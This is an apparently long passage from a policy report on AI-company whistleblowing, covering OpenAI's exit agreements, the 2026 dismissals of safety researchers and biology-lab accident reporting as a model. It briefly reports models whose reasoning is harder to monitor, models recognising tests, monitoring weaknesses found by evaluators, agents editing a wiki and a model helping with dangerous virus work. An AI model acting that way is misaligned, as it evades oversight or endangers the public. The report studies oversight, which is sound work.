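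Such an office has to exist, and its staff have to understand the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies have technical experts available, keep reporters' identities confidential, and publish figures on how many reports they receive and what came of them. Without these measures, a rule that sends every employee to one office could lead to more reports being ignored than under any company hotline. Until California or the federal government has a suitable office, Ruth can limit the risk herself. Her first report could give the number of successful attempts, the kind of help the model gave, and the names of colleagues who could confirm it. She could hold back the virus's name and the prompts until an official had arranged a secure way to receive them.

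Even advocates of stronger protection disagree about whether it should cover reports to the press, and some have given conflicting advice. In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali, Koch and Ganz recommended that the federal bill protect public disclosure when other channels had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. In a guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch advised against including this protection in American laws because it would be unprecedented there. Their advice seems to be based on what they think legislators will accept, since they acknowledge that international best practice protects such disclosures in cases of grave danger.

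The European conditions are a reasonable compromise for most kinds of wrongdoing. For a dangerous biological capability, they would work better if the law also distinguished revealing that the danger exists from revealing how to reproduce it. Ruth could tell a journalist that her company was about to release a model that had helped with dangerous virus work, and the public could pressure the company without learning which virus was involved. No American law expressly protects even this limited warning.

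## What deters employees from taking findings outside?

Ruth's legal rights are useful only if she is willing to use them. By the time she tests the new model, she will have signed a confidentiality agreement and accepted shares that she forfeits if she leaves early. She also knows that OpenAI has fired safety researchers it accused of sharing information with outsiders, although the company denies firing anyone for raising concerns.

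### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement went further than an NDA because it covered public information as well, so a former employee who had signed could not have said that a published system card was misleading. It also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed.

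OpenAI could press departing employees to sign because much of their pay came as equity, which becomes the employee's own ("vests") in stages. Under the exit documents, they could lose all their vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done, if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. Some had seven days to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

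Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former OpenAI employee who stayed silent had no complaint or had signed away the right to make one.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, though his signature doesn't prove he had read every clause. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

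The threat could deter employees from speaking out even if OpenAI never carried it out, so Altman's statement that the company never had is less reassuring than it sounds.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. Such terms could break the SEC's rule against impeding reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit documents. The SEC does not normally confirm that it is investigating a company, so its silence does not show whether the complaint was right.

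### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 withheld their names. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," the signatories wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that because governments had too little oversight of the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

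The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which VentureBeat described as protection for whistleblowers and critics. The table compares each principle with the situation in December 2026, mainly at OpenAI, where most of the signatories had worked.

| What the signatories asked for | How far it has been met |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial punishment for such criticism | Mostly met at OpenAI, which dropped the terms for most former staff. California bans contracts that would prevent a protected disclosure, but this does not cover public criticism in general |
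| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, California requires an anonymous channel for some current staff, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Former staff have fewer options, and the independent body is missing |
| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body if they protect trade secrets | Disputed. OpenAI says that it encourages criticism; the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 say that the culture is changing |
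| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Not met. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to an outside authority, which is a narrower promise |

Companies can fairly object to the last demand, because an impatient employee might decide after a week that the other processes had failed. A company could address this by setting a deadline for its own reply. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for concerns about dangerous models, so its employees cannot tell when the internal process has failed.

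Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter's signatories accused their employers of recklessness but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may have silenced them, or they may have had nothing very alarming to reveal, so the letter is better evidence about the contracts than about the models. A signatory could perhaps have described a rushed safety review without revealing how any model worked.

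### Shares, visas and the next job

The terms that OpenAI dropped concerned vested equity, but employees who leave still normally lose any equity that has not vested. Suppose Ruth's company granted her shares worth $800,000, vesting evenly over four years. After 18 months, $300,000 worth has vested. If the company dismisses her then, she loses the other $500,000, or more if the share price has risen. Nobody has to threaten her, because such grants ordinarily work this way.

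Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, because the company usually decides when employees may sell and to whom. Anthropic recently listed its shares on the stock market, which should eventually give its former staff more freedom. But an employee there may now worry that a public warning would reduce the value of her colleagues' savings as well as her own.

Ruth may also need a visa. In the United States, a skilled worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A retaliation lawsuit takes far longer. For an employee with children at school in San Francisco, the risk of having to leave could easily matter more than the shares.

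Ruth's next job may depend on OpenAI too. Few organisations test the most capable models for dangerous biology, and the independent ones need access to the companies that build the models. OpenAI must approve each person the evaluator Transluce sends to its offices. If Ruth left OpenAI accused of mishandling information, an evaluator might hesitate to hire her for work that required OpenAI's approval, even if it thought the accusation was unfair.

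Employees may also keep quiet out of loyalty. Many safety researchers joined their company because they thought it was more careful than its competitors, and they can influence it only while they work there. Employees who think well of their colleagues will be slow to go to a reporter, and even critics often think well of the people they criticise. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

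A warning can also help a competitor. On September 1, 2026, The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made its reasoning harder to monitor. The public has good reason to know about this, because companies rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the technique would also interest rival developers. An employee trying to warn people would have had trouble explaining the danger without hinting at how the model worked.

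Limits on publishing can affect employees who don't think of themselves as whistleblowers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, cited limits on what he could publish when he left later that year. Researchers under such limits lose the most ordinary way of telling outsiders about a risk.

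The evidence on how often these pressures keep people quiet is poor. AIWI's interviews and survey, which may overrepresent worried insiders, cannot separate the effects of shares, visas and loyalty. The argument that each one deters people is mostly common sense, supported by a few personal accounts.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited a report by The Information that the company had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking confidential information.

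Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and technical secrets from spies, especially China's. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, he said. He also said the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. By his account, the alleged leak was a planning document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI said his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

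Both accounts of the dismissal could be true, since an employee can raise a sound concern and also break a rule about documents. Nobody has published the document, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive it was. The earlier warning is more troubling if his account of it is right, because the board is supposed to hear about security problems and he had not gone outside the company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

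On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees disputing the accusation. Each also posted an account on X, and the three accounts describe quite different events.

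Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to his account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak believed he was following them.

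**Mikita Balesni** also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but his account centres on his effort to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people could go on monitoring it. He says that OpenAI's executives and board members supported this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that Balesni was told he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

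**Jasmine Wang** was a programme manager on the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to evaluators. Wang says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. By her account, she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

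All three deny leaking the story about Astra to The Information, and say that they dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs.

#### OpenAI's side

OpenAI has not published an account of what any of the three researchers did. On October 9 it said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. A spokesperson also said a "pattern of misconduct" involved more than sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

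OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. An internal memo, which OpenAI shared with TechCrunch, praised the researchers' work and told the remaining staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its work needs "a high degree of trust".

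OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little, but they do not prevent it from naming the policies the three allegedly broke. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals because of the former employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, and describing the information in detail could reveal it.

#### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has produced no message, document or access record to support its accusations. The researchers have not published any written approval for what they shared, and Korbak says he never received a written reason for his dismissal. No outside body is known to have examined the evidence.

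As far as anyone knows, talking to METR was Korbak's job, as he said, and OpenAI has not denied it. But he may still have told METR something he was not allowed to share. A company can sensibly invite an evaluator in and still control what staff hand over, so Koch and his co-authors go too far when they think OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for sharing it. METR knows what Korbak told it, but it owes OpenAI confidentiality. In Balesni's case, the best evidence would be the edited material he sent out and accounts from the executives and board members who he says supported him.

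Wang's case should be the easiest to check. If she asked IT to remove her access, there is probably a record of the request, and the mail system should have logged what she opened and when. One email opened by mistake and reported at once would be a strange reason to dismiss anyone. A record of repeated visits to the executive's inbox would make the dismissal much easier to understand.

The timing of the dismissals looks suspicious. All three researchers had posted on X in September, calling for AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety concerns. According to Koch, they were dismissed two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. But OpenAI may have begun its investigation well before then, and other employees also spoke out that month. One of them, Daniel Selsam, warned publicly that models increasingly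 recognise when people are testing them, and a news report in late November still described him as an OpenAI researcher. This is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates public warnings, but it does not establish why the three researchers were dismissed.

#### The phones and the Signal messages

On October 22, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* summarises the report. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had allowed Greenblatt and other outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The company considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Its public statement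 of October 9 had not mentioned Signal.

This strengthens OpenAI's case. A company cannot check what an employee revealed in a message that has deleted itself. By August, members of Congress were also asking OpenAI for records of the break-in, so it had reason to want staff to keep their messages. Still, many people use disappearing messages routinely, and using them does not show that anyone sent something improper. The setting may also have deleted messages that would have helped the researchers' own case.

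The public still does not know which of the three used the setting, when, or what the chats were about. Staff might have had several legitimate reasons to message Greenblatt that summer. OpenAI was working with Greenblatt's organisation on more than one project, and METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They found weaknesses in the version they examined, which was no longer in use. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live system, but METR has not checked this.

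The search could also deter people who have never spoken to an evaluator. If Ruth had written to the Attorney General from her phone and security staff then asked her to unlock it, she would have to either reveal her report or look guilty by refusing. The search could expose a whistleblower even if the company wasn't looking for one.

#### What happened to the outside evaluators?

In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of its four evaluators in November. But the access OpenAI announced then was narrower than Altman had promised in September, and by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed it further. No public evidence connects these limits to the dismissals. BNN Bloomberg reported that when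 OpenAI defended the dismissals on October 9, it also said it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators, which suggests that the programme was not an afterthought.

### Where does authorised work with an evaluator end?

Even if OpenAI is right that each of the three researchers broke a clear rule, their former colleagues still need to know what the rule was. A safety researcher whose job includes talking to METR has now seen OpenAI dismiss METR's main technical contact, and has heard only that the dismissal involved "sensitive information", which describes nearly everything an evaluator wants to know.

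Ruth, a hypothetical employee, is helping an outside evaluator at her company. On Sunday evening he messages her phone to ask whether a certain monitor was running during a test. She knows it was not. He was invited in to find out exactly this, but it is also a confidential weakness in the company's security. Answering on an unapproved app may count as a leak, but if she waits for a lawyer's permission, he may finish his visit without learning the most important thing about the test. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so even a one-day delay would matter.

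A cautious employee would wait before taking findings outside, and after October she would probably wait longer, even if no one intended that effect. The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were normal until the week before. They have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But the company thought it necessary to tell staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, which suggests that at least some were worried.

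The company could remove much of the doubt with a short written rule for each engagement, listing who may speak to the evaluator, which subjects are off limits, which apps to use, and who can answer an unclear question within hours. The rule would also promise that an employee who makes an honest mistake will get a warning first. It would take OpenAI very little effort, and the company could publish most of it without revealing any secrets. It would also strengthen the company's position in a future dispute, because nobody could say that policies "were being developed in real time", as the researchers said of the Hugging Face investigation.

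The November agreements made it clearer who may speak to Apollo, because OpenAI approves those employees in advance. An approved researcher now has better protection against misunderstandings than Korbak says he had. But all other employees now know that they are not allowed to speak to Apollo, and American whistleblower laws would generally not protect them if they did.

### Resigning and publishing

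Some employees leave before speaking out. They give up their unvested shares and influence, but the company can no longer dismiss them, and an article in a national magazine reaches more people than a hotline report.

David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, two days after the news of the three dismissals. TechCrunch reported no connection between the two. Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years and had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He was probably among the people who knew best what OpenAI's system cards contained and omitted.

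In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he criticised OpenAI's culture and argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

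His argument is serious, and he was well placed to make it. But the main example in press accounts of his essay is the Hugging Face break-in, which had been public since July. Readers learned what an experienced insider thought of the company, which is valuable because he wrote its reports, but little about specific dangers that OpenAI had not already disclosed. If his confidentiality obligations allowed it, he could have strengthened his case by describing a launch where staff wanted more time and did not get it.

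Other departing employees have described their concerns more vaguely. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI very publicly within a week in February 2026. One wrote an opinion article for The New York Times, and others posted farewells on social media. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a two-page letter with footnotes, warning that "The world is in peril". 10News reported that he also suggested it was hard to make sure values really guided actions, but the quoted passages don't mention a specific test, model or decision.

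These people may have had nothing specific to reveal, or their NDAs may have made them careful. People give up a lot when they resign, so a resignation is good evidence that someone sincerely objects, but weaker evidence of what they object to. People also leave for several reasons at once, and in their resignation letters they usually give only the ones that reflect best on them.

Sometimes employees speak out without resigning. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI had a non-zero chance of destroying humanity within a decade. Dario Amodei then published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. Hubinger was giving an opinion about AI in general, which is easier for an employee to do than disclosing that a particular model due out next week has failed a test.

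### Speaking anonymously

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios article published on November 24, 2026, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Rank-and-file researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. Some staff feared that new internal-only models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and some thought the companies should pause training. Others were confident that people could keep control even if the models' abilities grew sharply.

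Twenty interviews are much harder to dismiss than one resignation letter. They suggest that others shared Robinson's worry, and not only at OpenAI. But "people familiar with internal discussions" may not be employees, and reporters do not choose their sources at random, so the article cannot show what share of staff hold these views. The summary also gives no new test results for the unreleased models, which the researchers fear most.

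Reporting that relies on anonymous sources can still be specific. The Reuters story about the German wiki in September relied partly on unnamed people, but the outside researchers who had found the agents' edits gave Reuters the edits as evidence. Readers could see that something had happened without having to trust anyone's character. The same was true of the reporting on the exit agreements, because Piper had the documents.

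| Route | Example | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| Give documents to a journalist | Exit agreements, May 2024 | The contract terms and the signatures |
| Complain to a regulator | SEC complaint, July 2024 | The allegations, once the press had them; no finding by the SEC |
| Sign an open letter | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Seven of the signatories' names and the four demands; no particular danger |
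| Speak publicly while employed | Hubinger and Selsam, September 2026 | Their opinions about risk and testing |
| Resign and publish | Sharma, February 2026; Robinson, October 2026 | Their jobs and, in Robinson's case, incidents that were already public |
| Publish after dismissal | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Their roles; most of what they say about their dismissals depends on company records |
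| Speak anonymously | Axios, November 2026 | Very little, though the number of interviews makes the disagreement credible |

The people who gave Piper the exit documents got the quickest result in the table, with OpenAI changing its terms within a week. They had an advantage over Ruth because a contract is easy to understand and publishing it endangers nobody. She could resign and write that her company is careless, and readers might believe her. But to judge whether she is right, another biologist would need to know that the model gave the same help in six of ten more tries, and her NDA probably covers that result.

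## How do biology laboratories report accidents?

Ruth would find it easier to work out whom to tell if she worked in a university virus laboratory. If a contaminated needle went through her glove, she would have a named officer to call, a committee would have to review the accident, and the university might have to tell the government at once. American laboratories have had such rules for nearly 50 years. The rules have sometimes failed badly, and AI companies can learn from those failures too.

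### From the bench to the government

Ruth would probably first tell her principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory. An investigator may have a deadline and a reason to play the accident down, as a launch manager at an AI company might. But Ruth can report the accident without going through her boss. Mississippi State University's *Accident Reporting*, for example, directs staff to the biosafety officer or the chair of the biosafety committee.

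A university's biosafety officer inspects laboratories and investigates accidents. The officer does not need any particular experiment to succeed, but works for the university, which would want to avoid publicity about an accident.

An institutional biosafety committee approves risky experiments before they start and reviews accidents afterwards. The University of Louisville's *Investigating and Reporting Potential Violation(s) of National Institutes of Health Guidelines* gives the committee's chair, the safety director and the biosafety officer two business days to choose another committee member and begin investigating a possible violation. Institutions notify the government last, and only of the more serious cases.

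### What American laboratories must report

Institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, must follow the NIH Guidelines. How fast they must report an accident depends partly on the laboratory's biosafety level, which runs from 1 for the least dangerous work to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), an institution has 30 days to report a significant accident, illness or violation. It must report immediately if an accident clearly exposes someone at level 2, or might have exposed someone at level 3 or 4. The Guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an accident with a natural strain can fall outside them.

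The Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs it with the Department of Agriculture. Laboratories must register before they work with anything on the list. Anyone who has a listed agent must immediately report its theft, loss or release, even an unregistered hospital laboratory that found the agent in a patient's sample. They must then complete the full form within seven days of discovering the incident, according to the program's *FAQ*.

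The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, 190 of them from unregistered laboratories. It also received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. A "release" is an escape from the primary containment barriers or an exposure at work, whether or not anyone falls ill. Laboratories gave 945 people check-ups, monitoring or treatment, and none became ill.

People who distrust their own institution can use confidential channels run by the inspectors general of two federal departments. These channels have received at most five reports a year since 2015, although 8,902 people had permission to handle the listed agents at the end of 2024. The number of reports may be low because the ordinary channels work well enough that few people need another, or because few people know about or trust the confidential ones, but the programme's figures are not enough to tell which.

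### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NIH now requires institutions to publicly post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Accident reports are harder to get, because outsiders have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The first part of NIH (2022), a collection of such reports on the website of the campaign group Judicial Watch, runs to 1,184 pages.

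In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines and took comments until October 19. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural pathogens that cause disease in people. It would also cover all such research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects NIH does not pay for. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days.

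Institutions would also have to post every incident report on their own websites for at least five years. This includes minor cases that never go to NIH, such as an ordinary bite from a laboratory mouse, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). This publicity could make staff more reluctant to report, so NIH proposes a confidential route for near misses. Institutions could voluntarily send reports to a new national data centre, which would remove identifying details. NIH would not use those reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. However, the route is meant for institutions, so it would do little for a worker whose university does not want to report.

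| | NIH Guidelines | NIH draft policy | Federal Select Agent Program | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Institutions with NIH funding | Institutions with NIH funding | Anyone holding a listed agent | Licensed facilities |
| **What they report** | Significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Infections, dangerous escapes, incidents at levels 3 and 4, level 2 exposures needing specific treatment, and violations | Theft, loss or release | Exposures and certain other incidents with pathogens or toxins above the lowest risk group |
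| **Deadline** | 30 days; immediately for certain exposures | 24 hours, then a full report within 30 days | Immediately, then a full form within 7 days | Without delay, then a follow-up report |
| **What the public can see** | Committee minutes; incident reports on request | Committee minutes, all incident reports and a yearly NIH summary, with permitted redactions | Yearly totals | Yearly totals and causes |

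### Canada's national system

In Canada, a laboratory that handles pathogens above the lowest risk group needs a licence, regardless of who funds its work. A licensed laboratory must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada, and it later files a follow-up report on the causes and what it has done to address them. The agency also accepts voluntary reports, for example from laboratories exempt from licensing, according to its *Voluntary Incident Reporting*.

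*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest annual figures. The agency received 185 reports in 2024. It confirmed 71 exposures, which affected 132 people and led to one confirmed and two suspected infections. The median delay in reporting a confirmed exposure was five days, the shortest since 2020.

Laboratories could give several causes for each exposure and gave 2.35 on average. They named human factors in 62% of cases, faulty or ignored procedures in 38%, equipment in 34% and training in 32%. Staff often examined unidentified cultures on an open bench when they should have used a biological safety cabinet, an enclosed workspace with filtered air. Many wore gloves and laboratory coats but no mask or eye protection.

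The category "human factors" includes both honest mistakes and deliberate shortcuts. Laboratories assign the causes of their own accidents, and a manager can more easily write that a technician lost concentration than that the technician had too much work. The laboratories blamed management and oversight in only 28% of cases.

### Do more reports mean more accidents?

Canada had 67.5 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024, compared with 61.5 in 2023 and an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference from the long-run average was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Tran and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have become better at reporting. The agency had been running webinars, online courses and inspections to explain the rules, and the shorter delays fit this explanation. The end of pandemic restrictions may also have contributed.

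Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, counted 207 reports of all kinds in 2023, more than in 2024. This complicates the optimistic reading that laboratories simply became more willing to report, because the total would then probably have risen as well.

The American figures are stronger evidence of better reporting. In a report to Congress, HHS and USDA, the departments responsible for the Federal Select Agent Program, counted 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006. In 2024, registered laboratories alone reported 83 releases, even though their number had fallen from about 350 in 2007 to 230. It is much more likely that laboratories now report incidents their predecessors would have kept to themselves or not thought worth reporting than that they became several times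 more dangerous under closer supervision.

When accident reports rise, a regulator can look at illnesses and reporting delays to judge why. If reports of minor incidents increase while illnesses stay flat and delays shrink, people are probably reporting a larger share of incidents. If illnesses increase too, the laboratories may be getting more dangerous. A company that rewards managers for a low number of reports makes the cause harder to judge, because managers can lower the number by discouraging reports.

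### Texas A&M hid four cases for a year

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught Brucella, a bacterium that causes long fevers, while cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to it. Her own doctor diagnosed her that April, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* (2007). The university did not report the infection to the CDC, although the law required it to.

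That same month, a hospital telephoned the university to say that three other workers had tested positive for Q fever, another disease on the federal list. The hospital told both the professor in charge and the university's biosafety officer, according to *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, a Sunshine Project press release based on the university's records. CDC did not hear about those cases either. University officials later said they had not believed that mere exposure required a report, according to Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M*. That explanation is a little easier to understand for the three workers, who had no symptoms, but it does not cover the Brucella patient, who had been ill.

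CDC's inspections missed the problem. Inspectors visited in 2006 while one of the infected workers was at home sick, but nobody told them about the illness, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, had been requesting the university's records since October 2006. In April 2007 it obtained documents about the Brucella infection, and the university reported the case to CDC that month, a year late. The group obtained the Q fever records in June. On June 30, CDC ordered the university to stop all work with listed agents. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never given a laboratory such a broad order.

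The hospital's call shows that news of the Q fever cases reached the biosafety officer quickly. The university then failed to report them, which would have been against its own interests. A records request uncovered the cases after the federal inspection had missed them. Texas A&M had to answer the request because it is a public university subject to the state's public information law, whereas the same request to a private company would have produced nothing.

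At a congressional hearing that October, legislators asked why an activist group had found what CDC's inspectors had missed. An official from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, replied that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting. CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* also reports that the GAO proposed clarifying what counts as an exposure, among other remedies. AI companies and regulators now have much the same argument about what counts as a critical safety incident.

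### CDC's leaders learned late about a bird flu accident

CDC later had a reporting failure of its own. In early 2014, one of its influenza laboratories accidentally contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that has killed hundreds of people. It sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory that studies poultry disease. Chickens there died unexpectedly, and in May the poultry scientists identified H5N1 and told the CDC laboratory.

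CDC's leaders did not find out until July, roughly six weeks later, while finishing a report on an unrelated anthrax accident. Nobody had caught the virus, since both laboratories had kept it in high containment.

In this case, one laboratory successfully warned the other, but the reporting channel from CDC's influenza laboratory to CDC's leaders failed. The scientists who knew about the mistake could investigate it, but only the leaders could ask whether other CDC laboratories were making similar ones. The early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in stalled similarly.

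CDC announced on July 11 that it had stopped shipping high-hazard material. Five days later, the GAO called the oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and self-policing in a report, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That criticism applied especially to CDC and the Department of Agriculture, because they jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program and the two laboratories in the bird flu accident belonged to them.

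### How many accidents go unreported?

Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents go unreported. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that Canadian laboratories may not report some exposures, and say that the scale "cannot be estimated". But several signs suggest that official counts and published studies miss many accidents.

Reviews of published cases give low numbers. Blacksell and colleagues (2024) searched the literature for laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, according to the summary in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Procedural errors accounted for 69.3%. A literature search finds only accidents that somebody wrote up, and journals are unlikely to publish reports of routine infections with common bacteria.

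A rough comparison with Canada suggests that the worldwide review's method misses many infections. The review found about 14 cases a year. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 infected people in Canada alone between 2016 and 2024, or four a year. Canada has about one in 200 of the world's people, and it surely does not have more than a quarter of the world's laboratory infections. Its figure includes suspected cases, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

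Even a compulsory system depends on someone noticing the accident. The route of exposure was unknown for 11 of Canada's 36 infected people (31%), compared with 10% of those who were exposed but not infected. The infected were also less likely to see an occupational health specialist in the first week and more likely to see a doctor later. Many probably didn't realise that anything had happened until they felt ill. Others may have had similar accidents, stayed healthy and never reported them.

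Accident totals also depend on which accidents a system covers. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003. But in 2009 an American researcher died of plague after a laboratory exposure, and doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 92 other people. The plague bacterium is on the federal list, but the regulations exempted this weakened strain. The program's statement can therefore be accurate and still make laboratory work look safer than it is.

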